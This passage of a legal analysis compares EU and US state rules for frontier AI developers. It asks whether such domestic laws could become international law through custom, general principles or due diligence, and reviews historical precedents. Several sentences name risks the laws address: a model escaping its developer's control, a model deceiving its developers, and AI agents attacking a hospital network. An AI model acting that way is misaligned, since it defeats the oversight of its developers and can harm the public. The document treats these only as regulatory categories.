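The comparison that matters for a treaty is between the EU rules and the enacted US state laws. Their overlap consists of duties on a developer with annual revenue above $500 million whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train. In the EU, in California and, from 2027, in New York, such a developer must:

- assess whether the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, or escape its developer's control;
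- document how it assesses and limits those risks;
- have measures to protect the model's weights against theft;
- report at least those serious incidents in which loss of control over the model causes death or serious injury.

Public authorities in all three places can seek or impose fines for breaches. Illinois will join them when its own framework duties start in 2028. The shared requirements do not include publishing the safety framework, an independent audit, a shutdown capability or a ban on releasing a dangerous model.

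The EU's requirements are somewhat stronger than those in the United States. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can say that a developer's measures were too weak. A company that promised little in its framework and kept to it would have a good defence in California, where the law mainly holds companies to their own frameworks, but a poor one in the EU. A treaty drafter would have to choose between requiring developers to limit risk and requiring them to disclose how they do so, and the US state laws support only the milder disclosure duty.

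California requires more public disclosure than the EU. It makes large developers publish their frameworks, with redactions, so that journalists and researchers can check them. In the EU, developers send the full framework and the model report to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The Code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A treaty could require a report to a national regulator and leave publication to each country, but it would lose much of what SB 53 was designed to achieve.

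The EU's list of harms is longer than SB 53's, as it also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The two overlap only partly on cyberattacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the EU's "cyber offence" also includes a model that helps a human hacker.

These definitions affect which incidents developers must report. The attack on Hugging Face would count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, with a first report due within five days. Because it killed and injured nobody, it would probably be reportable in California only under a narrower clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's legislature chose this result deliberately. A State Assembly analysis of late amendments to SB 53 described a change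 that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Negotiators could therefore agree on a deadline of, say, 72 hours and still disagree about which incidents it covers.

The EU and California rules seem to differ most on penalties. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum penalty is €300 million, while SB 53's is $1 million per violation. This difference may be the easiest to settle, because a treaty could require each country to set effective penalties and leave the amounts to national law.

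### What the tenfold gap between thresholds means

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but half the 10^26 required for California's and New York's rules to apply.

In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission and carry out all the duties in Article 55, unless it successfully contests the presumption. In California, the model is not a frontier model, so SB 53 does not require a framework or an incident report for it, however rich the developer is. Both results hold for every model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. This developer would have to more than double the training computation for its model to count as a frontier model in California.

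A treaty with a threshold of 10^25 would therefore require the United States to regulate models that none of these state laws covers. A threshold of 10^26 would suit both sides if the treaty let countries set stricter rules, because the EU could keep its lower threshold. But countries with no AI law of their own could then ratify the treaty and still leave the model in this example unregulated.

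## Can domestic laws count as international law without a treaty?

Negotiators could use a treaty to reconcile the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations with California's 10^26. Without a treaty, domestic AI laws can still affect international law in three ways. They can count as state practice that helps form a custom, they can be evidence of a general principle common to the world's legal systems, or they can help show how much care a country owes others under an existing duty. Custom is the best-known route and probably the hardest for ordinary legislation, because a custom forms only when states believe international law requires the practice, and legislators rarely believe that about the laws they pass.

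Lawyers usually start with the 2018 conclusions of the International Law Commission, a UN body, when testing whether a rule is customary international law. The conclusions mainly explain how to identify existing customary rules and only occasionally address how new ones form.

### California's laws as American practice

California's statutes count as American practice because the acts of a territorial unit are acts of the country. Under the United Nations commentary on Conclusion 5, SB 53 counts even though it only regulates companies at home. Administrative guidance to the private sector can count too, so California's officials could add a little to American practice by advising developers on how to comply.

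Under Conclusion 7, a lawyer must assess all of a country's available practice as a whole, and may give it less weight if it varies. In *Jurisdictional Immunities*, for example, Italy relied on a judgment of Greece's Supreme Court that denied immunity for the acts of foreign armed forces in wartime. But the Greek government had refused to enforce the judgment and had defended its refusal before the European Court of Human Rights. Greece's Special Supreme Court had taken the opposite view, as the Supreme Court itself later did. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

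Anyone who cited SB 53 as American support for a duty to regulate frontier AI would also have to consider it alongside the conduct of Congress, the president and US diplomats. Central organs usually outweigh a US state, and the United Nations commentary gives the executive particular weight among them, though a country's constitutional arrangements may matter. A conflict between Washington and California would not necessarily defeat the argument. In the *Fisheries* case between the United Kingdom and Norway, the Court saw no need to attach much importance to a few contradictions in Norwegian practice over a long period. The state laws might be the best evidence of US practice if Washington left frontier AI unregulated, but they would probably count for very little if it actively opposed them.

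SB 1047 is a more unusual case because it was vetoed, and none of the sixteen conclusions deals with vetoed bills. Passing a bill is the conduct of a legislative organ, so the vote of August 2024 falls within the words of Conclusion 5, as does the veto. Together, the vote and the veto amount to a decision by California not to impose the duties in the bill.

The commentary's treatment of similar material supports the same conclusion. How officials use a statute may matter more than its text, and nobody ever applied SB 1047. Courts generally disregard a national judgment that a later one has overruled, and a legal adviser's published opinion is not evidence of a government's position if the government declined to follow it. A vetoed bill seems to deserve similar treatment.

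A failed bill could still provide some evidence of opinio juris. The United Nations commentary lists introducing draft legislation as one occasion on which a government may state its view of the law. A minister who tells parliament that international law requires a bill has made such a statement, even if the bill later fails. But Scott Wiener was a state senator who could not speak for the United States, and he defended SB 1047 as a way to codify the companies' own promises. Governor Newsom treated the bill as a policy choice that California was free to decline. Under Conclusion 9, practice that countries feel legally free to follow or disregard does not contribute to custom.

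### When the EU counts, and how many times

Conclusion 4 allows the practice of international organisations to count "in certain cases". The subject must fall within the organisation's mandate, or the rule must be addressed to organisations themselves, such as a rule on the treaties they conclude. The United Nations commentary covers practice under the exclusive powers that the EU exercises in place of its members, and also practice under non-exclusive powers that serve the same function as a country's powers.

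The AI Act seems to belong in this wider class. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to harmonise internal market rules, a power it shares with its member states. Yet the EU uses that power much as a national government would, by writing rules for companies, demanding documents from them and fining them. The case is strongest for general-purpose models, because the European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's chapter on them. National authorities do most of the supervising of high-risk systems, so if a French authority ordered a company to withdraw a recruitment tool, that would be French practice, even though the EU made the rule.

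Counting the AI Act as the practice of the EU and again as the practice of each of its 27 members, for 28 instances in all, would count one decision twice. The United Nations commentary offers no formula for this, but it says an organisation's practice "may be equated" with that of its members where it exercises their powers, which suggests that one stands in for the other. It also gives more weight to an organisation's practice if the organisation acts directly on behalf of its members or with their endorsement, and if it has many members. The AI Act therefore carries more weight than a law of France alone.

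Member governments voted on the Act in the Council of the EU, and the commentary treats what countries do inside an organisation as their own conduct. They also pass national measures to carry out the Act. But the votes record the same decision, and the national measures mostly show that members are keeping their obligations under EU law, which rests on treaties among them, so these measures are weak evidence of opinio juris. A member would add more evidence of its own if it went beyond what the Act demands, or told other governments that international law requires rules of this kind.

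Even if all 27 EU member states are counted, they make up only about a seventh of the UN's 193 members, and the geographical problem remains that all of them are in Europe.

### How general the practice must be

Conclusion 8 deliberately sets no number of countries that must follow a practice before it is general. Not every country has to take part, but those that do should include countries that had a chance to apply the rule and should represent the different interests at stake or different regions. This matters for frontier AI because most countries host no company that trains models with 10^26 operations. If such a country has no law, that may mean only that its government has had no developer to regulate, although it could, like the EU, regulate foreign models that people use there.

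The practice must also include that of countries the rule specially affects. According to the United Nations commentary, a rule on foreign investment would need the practice of countries that export capital and countries that receive it. By analogy, a rule on frontier models would concern the countries where developers work, chiefly the United States and China, and also countries that depend on those models or would suffer if one went wrong. The commentary notes that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. A small country whose hospitals rely on foreign AI could have a good claim to be included.

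To judge consistency, the Court asks whether countries have responded to the same problem in the same way. In *Fisheries*, it found that the ten-mile limit for drawing lines across bays had no general authority because some countries had adopted it and others had chosen different limits. The same objection applies to compute thresholds, since the EU's is 10^25 and California's is 10^26, and neither could count as the customary figure. A vaguer rule that both laws satisfy, such as a duty on countries to make developers assess catastrophic risks, would more easily meet the consistency test.

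The commentary also rules out "instant custom", so some period must pass in which countries actually follow the practice.

### Why a statute rarely shows a sense of legal duty

A parliament that regulates AI usually wants to protect the public, reassure voters or help its own industry. Passing a law for these reasons shows that it believes international law allows it to regulate, but not that it feels legally obliged to. Opinio juris, the belief that international law permits or requires a practice, can support a customary right as well as a duty. Many AI laws could therefore fairly easily support a customary right to regulate foreign developers who sell into a state's market. A customary duty to regulate developers would need separate evidence that states believe international law requires them to do so.

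The classic judgment on this point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, eight people died, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that only a ship's own country could prosecute, and pointed out that other countries had rarely done so. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument. Even if prosecutions were rare, that showed only that countries had often abstained from them, and a custom would exist only if they had been "conscious of having a duty to abstain". By the same reasoning, similar domestic laws would create a custom only if countries passed them because they believed they had a legal duty to.

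The *Asylum* case of 1950 concerned Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a politician who took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima after a failed rebellion in Peru. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom allowed it to decide alone, and with binding effect on Peru, that his offence was political. The International Court of Justice found the practice too contradictory to establish such a custom, citing in part a series of asylum conventions that some countries had ratified and others had rejected. Where governments had respected asylum, they seemed to have acted from convenience or political expediency. Countries that copy the AI Act may also be acting for those reasons, rather than because they believe international law requires it.

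*Nicaragua* (1986) is more favourable to the creation of new custom. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Because an American reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter, it had to decide the case on custom. The Court held that it was enough for countries to generally follow a rule and treat departures from it as breaches. A government even confirms the rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception.

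The Court in *Nicaragua* also found opinio juris partly in the consent of governments to General Assembly resolutions. If a resolution declared that countries already have a legal duty to supervise dangerous AI, votes for it could supply the evidence of opinio juris that domestic laws lack. The United Nations commentary advises caution, since governments often vote for political reasons, and negative votes and abstentions count as evidence against the rule. Even though Nicaragua and the United States largely agreed on what the rule was, the Court still had to satisfy itself that the practice of countries confirmed it.

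If the legislature has not said that customary law requires the measure, a lawyer might still argue that the country acted from a sense of legal duty, since it burdened its own leading AI companies while its rivals did not burden theirs. But the country also expects the measure to make it safer, so self-interest is enough to explain the law.

The silence of other governments adds little evidence of a legal rule. Under Conclusion 10, a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance, but only if those governments knew of the practice, had time to respond, and had some reason to. SB 53 imposes nothing on Japan or Brazil, so their failure to protest doesn't show whether they think they must pass a similar law.

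### The case for inferring opinio juris from practice

Some jurists think this approach sets too high a standard. The British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht argued in 1958 that uniform conduct by governments should count as evidence of opinio juris unless someone shows that they had no such intention. Judge Tanaka, dissenting in the *North Sea* cases, thought courts could infer legal conviction only from the existence of a custom and the need for it, because they cannot discover the motive behind each act. Judge Sørensen, also dissenting, relied on Lauterpacht. In 1987 the American scholar Frederic Kirgis proposed a sliding scale on which very frequent and consistent practice needs little separate proof of conviction. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, likewise concluded in 2000 that sufficiently general practice usually makes separate proof unnecessary.

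These writers have a serious point, because a parliament of several hundred people has no single motive and governments seldom explain themselves in legal terms. There is also an old puzzle about how a custom could ever start if the first countries to follow a rule must already believe, wrongly, that it is law.

The International Law Commission requires evidence of both elements of customary law: state practice and acceptance of that practice as law. Under Conclusion 3, the same document may serve as evidence of both, as when a national court grants immunity and explains that international law requires it. Some writers have proposed playing down one element or dropping it, but according to the United Nations commentary, neither governments nor the case law have adopted their theories.

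For AI laws, the choice between the two views may matter less than it seems. Proof of another intention defeats Lauterpacht's presumption, and modern legislatures publish their reasons. SB 53's findings give only domestic reasons. Article 1 of the EU AI Act lists its purposes as improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, and protecting against harm. Inferring a legal duty from practice works best where duty is the only plausible explanation, as when a government releases a foreign diplomat it wants to prosecute, but AI statutes have many other plausible explanations.

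### Objectors, and custom among a few countries

If a custom on frontier AI began to form, a country would have to meet the strict terms of Conclusion 15 to stay outside it as a persistent objector. The objection must be clear, other countries must hear of it, and the objector must keep it up even after the rule forms. The objecting country must also prove its status. A general complaint that regulation slows innovation would probably not be clear enough, because it doesn't address whether the policy is law. Newsom's veto message would not qualify either, because he addressed it to California's legislators.

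The United Nations commentary distinguishes this from cases where so many countries object that no rule forms at all. For example, some governments opposed the twelve-mile limit for territorial seas partly because they hoped to keep a narrower limit for everyone. American opposition to a duty to regulate frontier AI could prevent a rule from forming even with few allies, because a court would find it hard to call the practice general if it lacked the country with most of the leading developers. The United States would then not need an exemption.

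Custom can also exist among a small group of countries. In *Right of Passage* (1960), which concerned Portuguese enclaves inside India, the Court saw no reason why a custom could not exist between just two countries. The countries need not share a region, since Conclusion 16 allows for groups linked by a common cause, interest or activity. In principle, the EU and a few countries with similar AI laws could develop a custom of their own.

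The test for such a group is stricter, because every member must accept the practice as law towards the others. In *Right of Passage*, Portugal had a customary right to move civilians and goods to its enclaves, but not troops. Its troops had needed permission each time, and always getting it did not create a right, because the authorities could have refused. Countries that keep similar AI laws while each remains free to repeal its own are in much the same position as those authorities.

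In the 2018 debate, one member of the International Law Commission doubted that custom among countries with no regional link was useful, and feared that it would blur the line between custom and treaty. For AI, the doubt seems justified. If every country in the group must accept the duty anyway, the group could write a more precise treaty with less effort. This sort of custom also creates no obligations for countries outside the group, so it would change nothing for American and Chinese developers. California, New York and Illinois could not form such a group because they are all parts of one country.

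### Domestic laws as evidence of a general principle

General principles of law look better suited to domestic legislation, because national laws are the raw material and nobody has to prove opinio juris. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) contains the newest text on them, in twelve draft conclusions. A principle exists only if "the community of nations" recognises it. For one that comes from national law, a lawyer must show two things:

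- the principle is common to the various legal systems of the world, which requires a comparison of statutes, judgments and other material across the different regions;
- it can move to the international legal system, which it can do only so far as it is compatible with that system.

The International Law Commission adopted these conclusions in April 2026 and finished the commentaries in July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The Commission's 2026 report then went on the agenda of the General Assembly's legal committee (Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*). How governments receive the text will affect its authority.

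The comparison of legal systems must be "wide and representative". The EU Act and three American statutes alone would fall far short of that. A comparison that included more countries might still find a shared general duty of care, but many legal systems have long recognised that duty in their ordinary law on accidents, so AI statutes would only be new examples of a principle that doesn't depend on them.

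Transferring the principle to international law is difficult. Domestic law places the duty on a company, which a court can order to pay. International law would have to make it a duty that governments owe one another, which no national statute contains. Conclusion 10 does not rule this out, since it lists substantive rights and obligations among the things that a general principle can support. But the UAE Mission to the UN argued in its comments that the International Court of Justice has very rarely referred to such principles, and mostly on questions of procedure. A court asked to base a new and expensive AI duty on a general principle would have few examples to follow.

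Smaller groups of countries may be able to use Conclusion 12, which leaves open whether general principles with a limited scope of application exist. A Council of Europe summary identifies it as a new provision in the final text. European countries might one day argue that their AI laws reveal such a principle, but they would have to make the whole argument themselves because the conclusion does not establish that such principles exist.

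### Due diligence and the duty to prevent harm

International law already has a duty of care between countries, and this is where domestic AI laws could matter soonest. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traced due diligence to the nineteenth century, when governments and arbitrators applied it to neutral countries and to the protection of foreigners and their property. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a country must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other countries. Courts have recognised the idea more widely since the 1980s, according to the United Nations' Spanish edition of the paper.

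According to a Columbia Law School post on climate law, the customary rule against significant environmental harm requires a country to act with due diligence, not to achieve a particular result. If a chemical plant explodes and its fumes cross the border, the government may be in breach if it never inspected the plant, but not if it supervised the plant properly.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that this duty is customary law and applies to the climate. Countries must use "all means reasonably available to them" to prevent significant harm, and the Court called the standard for the climate stringent. It expected governments to regulate private as well as public operators and to enforce those rules. It also treated scientific knowledge, international standards and a country's own capabilities as relevant to how much care is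 due. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight as statements of the law.

Both sides in a dispute over this duty could cite domestic AI laws. If AI agents built in California broke into a hospital network in Japan and patients died, Japan could complain that the United States had failed to take care. Because California's conduct counts as its own, the United States could cite SB 53 to show that it made developers assess and report on such risks. Japan could reply that the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as document them, that American companies already comply with this in Europe, and that the same measures were therefore reasonably available in California. An EU rule would then help set the standard for the United States, even though the United States never accepted that rule.

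This argument avoids the problem that defeats most claims about custom, because Japan would not need to show that the EU legislated out of legal duty. The duty to prevent harm already exists, and the AI Act is only evidence of what a careful government can do. The care required would also depend on a country's circumstances, so a poor country with no AI developers and few regulators would not owe the same care as the United States.

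Lawyers have begun to apply the duty to AI. An article on AI agents in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that countries must exercise care when they allow people to develop or deploy such agents on their territory. On this view, the duty protects private companies and individuals abroad as well as foreign governments. The article qualifies the claim with "arguably", and three problems justify that caution.

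The first question is what kinds of harm the duty covers. The climate opinion is about the environment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Deaths in a hospital might qualify, but stolen data or a disinformation campaign would be much harder to include. Costa Rica takes the broader position that the customary duty extends to non-physical harm, including harm through digital technology, such as online incitement and disinformation. Several other governments, including Estonia, Finland and France, also regard due diligence in cyberspace as binding. But a UN group of government experts, which had to reach consensus, could not agree on a duty. In 2021 it wrote only that the corresponding norm "raises the expectation" that a country will take reasonable steps against harmful activity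 on its territory.

McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, raised a more basic objection. He argued that a particular rule of international law may require due diligence, but that one must examine that rule to learn whether it does and what it demands. If he is right, a claimant cannot apply the due diligence standard from climate law to AI without first identifying a rule that forbids the harm in question. For many AI harms, whether such a rule exists is disputed.

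The duty is still vague, but environmental law suggests what a fuller version might contain. According to a United Nations account of the rules on transboundary harm, the Rio Declaration of 1992 called on countries to enact effective environmental legislation, assess the impact of activities likely to cause significant harm, and give early warning to countries that an activity may affect. An AI version could require a country to have working legislation on frontier developers, make them assess severe risks before release, and warn other governments when a model escapes control. That would carry over the broad aims of the Californian and European laws, but not a threshold of 10^26 operations, a 72-hour deadline or a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, because a country could show reasonable care with different figures.

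The International Law Commission is studying due diligence but is far from an answer. It added the topic to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its official guide, *Due diligence in international law*. Her first report, which the Commission debated from 29 June to 7 July 2026, covered the concept's history, the available material and the possible form of the outcome. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, praised the report in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* and called due diligence "one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law". The Commission took seven years to get from a first report on general principles to a final text with commentaries. At that pace, it would finish its work on due diligence in about 2033.

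## Which domestic rules have become international law before, and how?

Several domestic rules have later become binding on other countries, usually after ten years or more. Rules on ships' lights and on the seabed became customary international law. Laws on Arctic shipping, foreign bribery and aerosol sprays led to treaties, and the aerosol rule began in a US state, Oregon. The EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, but the international scheme that followed was much weaker.

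### Ships' lights

The U.S. Supreme Court case *The Scotia* arose from a collision in the mid-Atlantic. On 9 January 1863 the British government issued rules on the lights that ships must carry at night. A steamship had to show a white light at its masthead, a green light on its right side and a red one on its left. A sailing ship carried the coloured lights but never the white one, so that other crews could tell the two apart. If a steamship and a sailing ship risked colliding, the steamship had to keep out of the way.

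English courts had held that Parliament could not make rules for foreign ships outside British waters. An act of 1862 therefore allowed Britain to issue an order applying its rules to a foreign country's ships everywhere, if that country's government was willing. Most of the countries that opted in did so in 1863. Congress passed almost identical rules on 29 April 1864, which Britain treated as American consent. By the end of 1864, more than thirty countries had accepted the rules, including almost all those with ships on the Atlantic.

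Countries had good reason to adopt the same system of ship lamps. Lamps are cheap, and they prevent collisions only if the approaching crew reads them correctly, so a country that kept its own system would have endangered its own sailors.

In April 1867 the Scotia, a British steamer, collided with the Berkshire, an American sailing ship that carried a single white light about four feet above its deck. The Scotia's deck officer had mistaken the light for the masthead light of a distant steamer. The Berkshire sank with its cargo, and its owners sued in New York. In March 1872 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It accepted that no single nation can change the law of the sea, but held that new rules on ships' lights had become part of that law because the main maritime countries had accepted them as obligatory.

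The decision was narrow, because the judges thought the Scotia blameless even under the old maritime law and applied the new rules only to ships of countries that had accepted them. Besides copying the British statute, nearly all of those governments had told Britain that its rules could govern their ships. Copied AI laws lack such evidence of legal acceptance. They would have closely similar evidence if an EU law invited foreign governments to place their own developers under EU rules and thirty of them agreed.

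### The continental shelf

On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman proclaimed that the natural resources of the continental shelf off the American coast were "appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control" (quoted in Heritage Foundation, 2024). He argued that the shelf was an extension of the land, and that oil pools under the sea often extended from pools under the shore. He also argued that using these resources would require cooperation from the shore, and that a country had to watch activities off its coast to protect itself.

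Any country with a continental shelf could give the same reasons for claiming it. *Truman proclamations* (Dunlap, 2021) describes a "chain reaction of maritime claims by coastal states around the world". A government that claimed its own shelf gained seabed and could hardly object to the American claim. According to the Heritage Foundation, no country has ever challenged that claim.

Lawyers then turned the claim into a general rule. The International Law Commission's 1951 draft articles followed Truman's thesis, as the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952) noted, but they did not adopt the geological definition of a shelf or set a fixed outer limit. The Convention on the Continental Shelf came in 1958, 13 years after Truman's proclamation. In 1969, 24 years after the proclamation, the *North Sea* judgment treated a coastal country's basic right to its shelf as customary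 international law.

The seabed claim spread easily because it gave each coastal country a right without imposing a costly duty on its companies. It is therefore a better precedent for a customary right to regulate foreign AI developers who sell in a country's market than for a duty to regulate domestic ones.

### Canada's Arctic law

After oil companies found oil in northern Alaska in 1968, they sent a tanker, the Manhattan, through the Northwest Passage in 1969 to test a shipping route. The voyage alarmed Canadians, who worried about sovereignty over the Passage and later about pollution. Canada's government introduced the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention Act on 8 April 1970, and the Act received Royal Assent on 26 June, according to Sutton (2025).

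The Act claimed control over foreign ships up to 100 nautical miles from land, when Canada's territorial sea was only 3 miles wide. *The Genesis of Article 234 of the UNCLOS* (Solski, 2021) explains that Canada could set rules for a ship's design, equipment and crew, or keep it out. *Canada Moves to Stop Arctic Pollution* (Svfrin) reports that the United States quickly refused to recognise such power over its ships on the high seas. Canada had expected protests, and the day before introducing the bill it withdrew disputes about pollution off its coasts from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that international law had not kept up with new realities and that Canada would help it develop.

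Canada's first attempts to win support failed. It proposed a principle of "special authority" over nearby seas at the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm. The conference passed the proposal on to other bodies. In 1973 a committee at a conference on pollution from ships accepted a clause that would have suited Canada, by 29 votes to 10. The Soviet Union then withdrew its support on last-minute instructions from Moscow. The clause won 26 votes to 22 in the full conference, short of the two-thirds it needed.

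Canada succeeded at the next conference, which covered the whole law of the sea, by asking for less. It had wanted special powers wherever the sea was unusually dangerous or vulnerable, which could have included shallow channels and crowded shipping lanes. In August 1974 it told the United States that it would settle for icy waters. The United States still wanted the UN's maritime agency to review any special rules. The Soviet Union rejected outside review of its Arctic rules, and in February 1976 it joined Canada in proposing a text that didn't require review. The United States gave way on review, and in return Canada supported the American position on free passage through international straits, which mattered far more to a naval power. The three delegations had a provisional deal by mid-April 1976.

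Canada's 1970 Act led to Article 234 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets coastal countries make and enforce pollution rules for ships in waters that ice covers for most of the year. The rules must not discriminate and must have due regard to navigation. Governments adopted the convention in 1982, 12 years after the Act, and it entered into force 12 years later, in 1994. The United States has never joined the convention and has objected to how Canada and Russia use Article 234.

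Other maritime countries gave up little, because few of their ships used these waters. Negotiators of an AI treaty might likewise start with a small part of the domestic rules, such as testing whether models can help people make biological weapons, and win a reluctant government's consent with a concession in another field.

### Foreign bribery

President Jimmy Carter signed the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Legislative History*). The Act, which followed the Watergate scandal, bans companies from bribing foreign officials. According to *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017), Germany, Britain and other rich countries did not prohibit foreign bribery at the time, and even let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they would lose contracts to foreign rivals, and the US government responded by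 hardly enforcing the law, bringing only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996.

Opponents of the Act tried to have it repealed, but Congress instead pressed successive presidents to get other countries to adopt similar rules. Efforts at the UN failed because of Cold War politics and an argument over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, other governments did not accept that corruption was a trade issue. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted a general statement against bribery in 1976 but did not follow it up.

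In 1988 Congress again told the executive to seek an agreement, and named the OECD as its preferred forum. Opinion elsewhere changed in the 1990s. Economists at the World Bank and other institutions showed how much corruption damaged poor countries, and bribery scandals at home made it harder for European governments to defend bribery abroad. The campaign group Transparency International and the International Chamber of Commerce lobbied for a treaty. Even so, OECD governments could not agree until 1996 to recommend ending tax deductions for bribes.

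Thirty-three countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in Paris in December 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It entered into force in February 1999, 21 years after the American law. Each party must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials and set accounting standards that stop companies from hiding the payments.

American enforcement then rose sharply, to 428 cases between 1997 and 2016. Seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. Brewster argues that the treaty made this possible because foreign governments stopped obstructing American prosecutions and began to help gather evidence, so American companies no longer bore the cost alone. She attributes part of the increase to a 2002 law on corporate fraud that gave prosecutors stronger tools. Many other countries in the treaty have enforced it weakly.

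This is probably the closest precedent for safety duties on AI developers, because it also began with a government that restricted its own companies but not their foreign rivals. It suggests that complaints about unfair competition can lead to a treaty as well as to repeal. But the American law was mostly ineffective for its first twenty years. It was also a federal law, so the legislators who heard the complaints could press the president to negotiate, whereas California's legislators don't have that influence over American diplomats.

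### From Oregon to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In June 1975 Oregon became the first US state to ban CFCs in aerosols, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The ban applied to sales after 1 March 1977 and exempted medical sprays such as asthma inhalers, under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibition on sale or promotion; exemption for medical use* (2021).

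Three federal agencies ordered a national phase-out in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October that year, as the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) announced. The change was fairly easy by then because worried consumers had already turned away from sprays. CFC releases from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The federal consumer safety regulator, CPSC (1977), published estimates that the industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, and that consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year because sprays without CFCs were cheaper.

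Sweden planned its own ban for 1979, but most of Europe held back. Sunstein (2007) recounts that European governments doubted the science and feared job losses, and that the British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major CFC producer. The first international negotiations failed. Meanwhile, American producers, facing regulation at home, began to look for substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 (Grundmann, *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, 2012), 12 years after Oregon's ban and more than nine after the federal order.

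Sunstein attributes the ozone treaty's success to the costs and benefits that governments expected. The United States thought it would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and American companies supported the agreement. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change looked expensive to the United States, offered Americans little benefit, and lacked those companies' support. Grundmann disputes this explanation. If Sunstein is broadly right, a government that thinks AI safety rules protect its own people at a modest cost will adopt them without waiting for others, and will give up little by signing a treaty later.

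Oregon's influence is uncertain. It acted first, but the EPA attributed the federal phase-out to studies by the National Academy of Sciences and other researchers. The treaty also differed from Oregon's law, because it required countries to limit the chemicals themselves, whatever product they went into. The sequence still matters for California because a state and then the federal government regulated the problem before American diplomats could build on those rules abroad, and SB 53 does not yet have a federal counterpart.

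### The EU's charge on airlines

In 2008 the EU decided to add airlines to its emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and requires companies to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The law covered foreign airlines on flights to and from Europe. US airlines challenged it in the EU's Court of Justice and lost. The court ruled on 21 December 2011, according to GMF (2012), a think tank, and GreenAir News reported that the US government denounced the ruling.

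Congress then passed a law allowing the Secretary of Transportation to bar American airlines from taking part. The Senate approved it unanimously, and the House followed on 13 November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Update on Controlling Greenhouse Gases from International Aviation*. The EU backed down the same year, suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, time to design a global scheme.

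Vihma and van Asselt (2014), in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, thought that foreign opposition came more from power politics than from the design of the charge. If so, a better-drafted EU law would probably have met the same resistance. They also thought meaningful action by ICAO was a distant prospect, but its Assembly agreed on a scheme on 6 October 2016, meeting its own deadline. The possibility of the EU restoring its charge probably helped, though it is impossible to know what ICAO would have done otherwise.

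The scheme, known as CORSIA, requires less of airlines than the EU did. The 2016 agreement required them to offset only the growth in their emissions above the average for 2019 and 2020, according to the National Law Review. ICAO later replaced that baseline with one based on 2019 alone. Offsetting means paying for reductions elsewhere, so an airline can comply while its own emissions rise. The EU has repeatedly extended its exemption for long-distance flights. The European Commission was due to review CORSIA in 2026 and propose changes to EU law if appropriate, according to EASA's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*.

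The EU AI Act also covers foreign companies that serve the European market. The airline dispute shows that a court's approval does not protect such a law from foreign governments. AI developers have so far been less hostile than the airlines were, since most of the leading American developers signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice.

### Which conditions recur?

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might help a domestic rule become international law. Years run from the first domestic rule.

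| Domestic rule | International result | Years | Leading power wanted others bound | Cheap to copy | Compliance easy to see | Forum already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' lights (Britain, 1863) | Custom, recognised by a US court in 1872 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seabed claim (United States, 1945) | Treaty in 1958; Court treated the basic right as custom in 1969 | 13 to treaty, 24 to judgment | No, it wanted its own seabed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
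| Arctic shipping (Canada, 1970) | Article 234, adopted in 1982 | 12; 24 to entry into force | No, the United States resisted | Yes, for most countries | Partly | Yes |
| Foreign bribery (United States, 1977) | OECD convention, 1997 | 20; 21 to entry into force | Yes | No | No | Yes |
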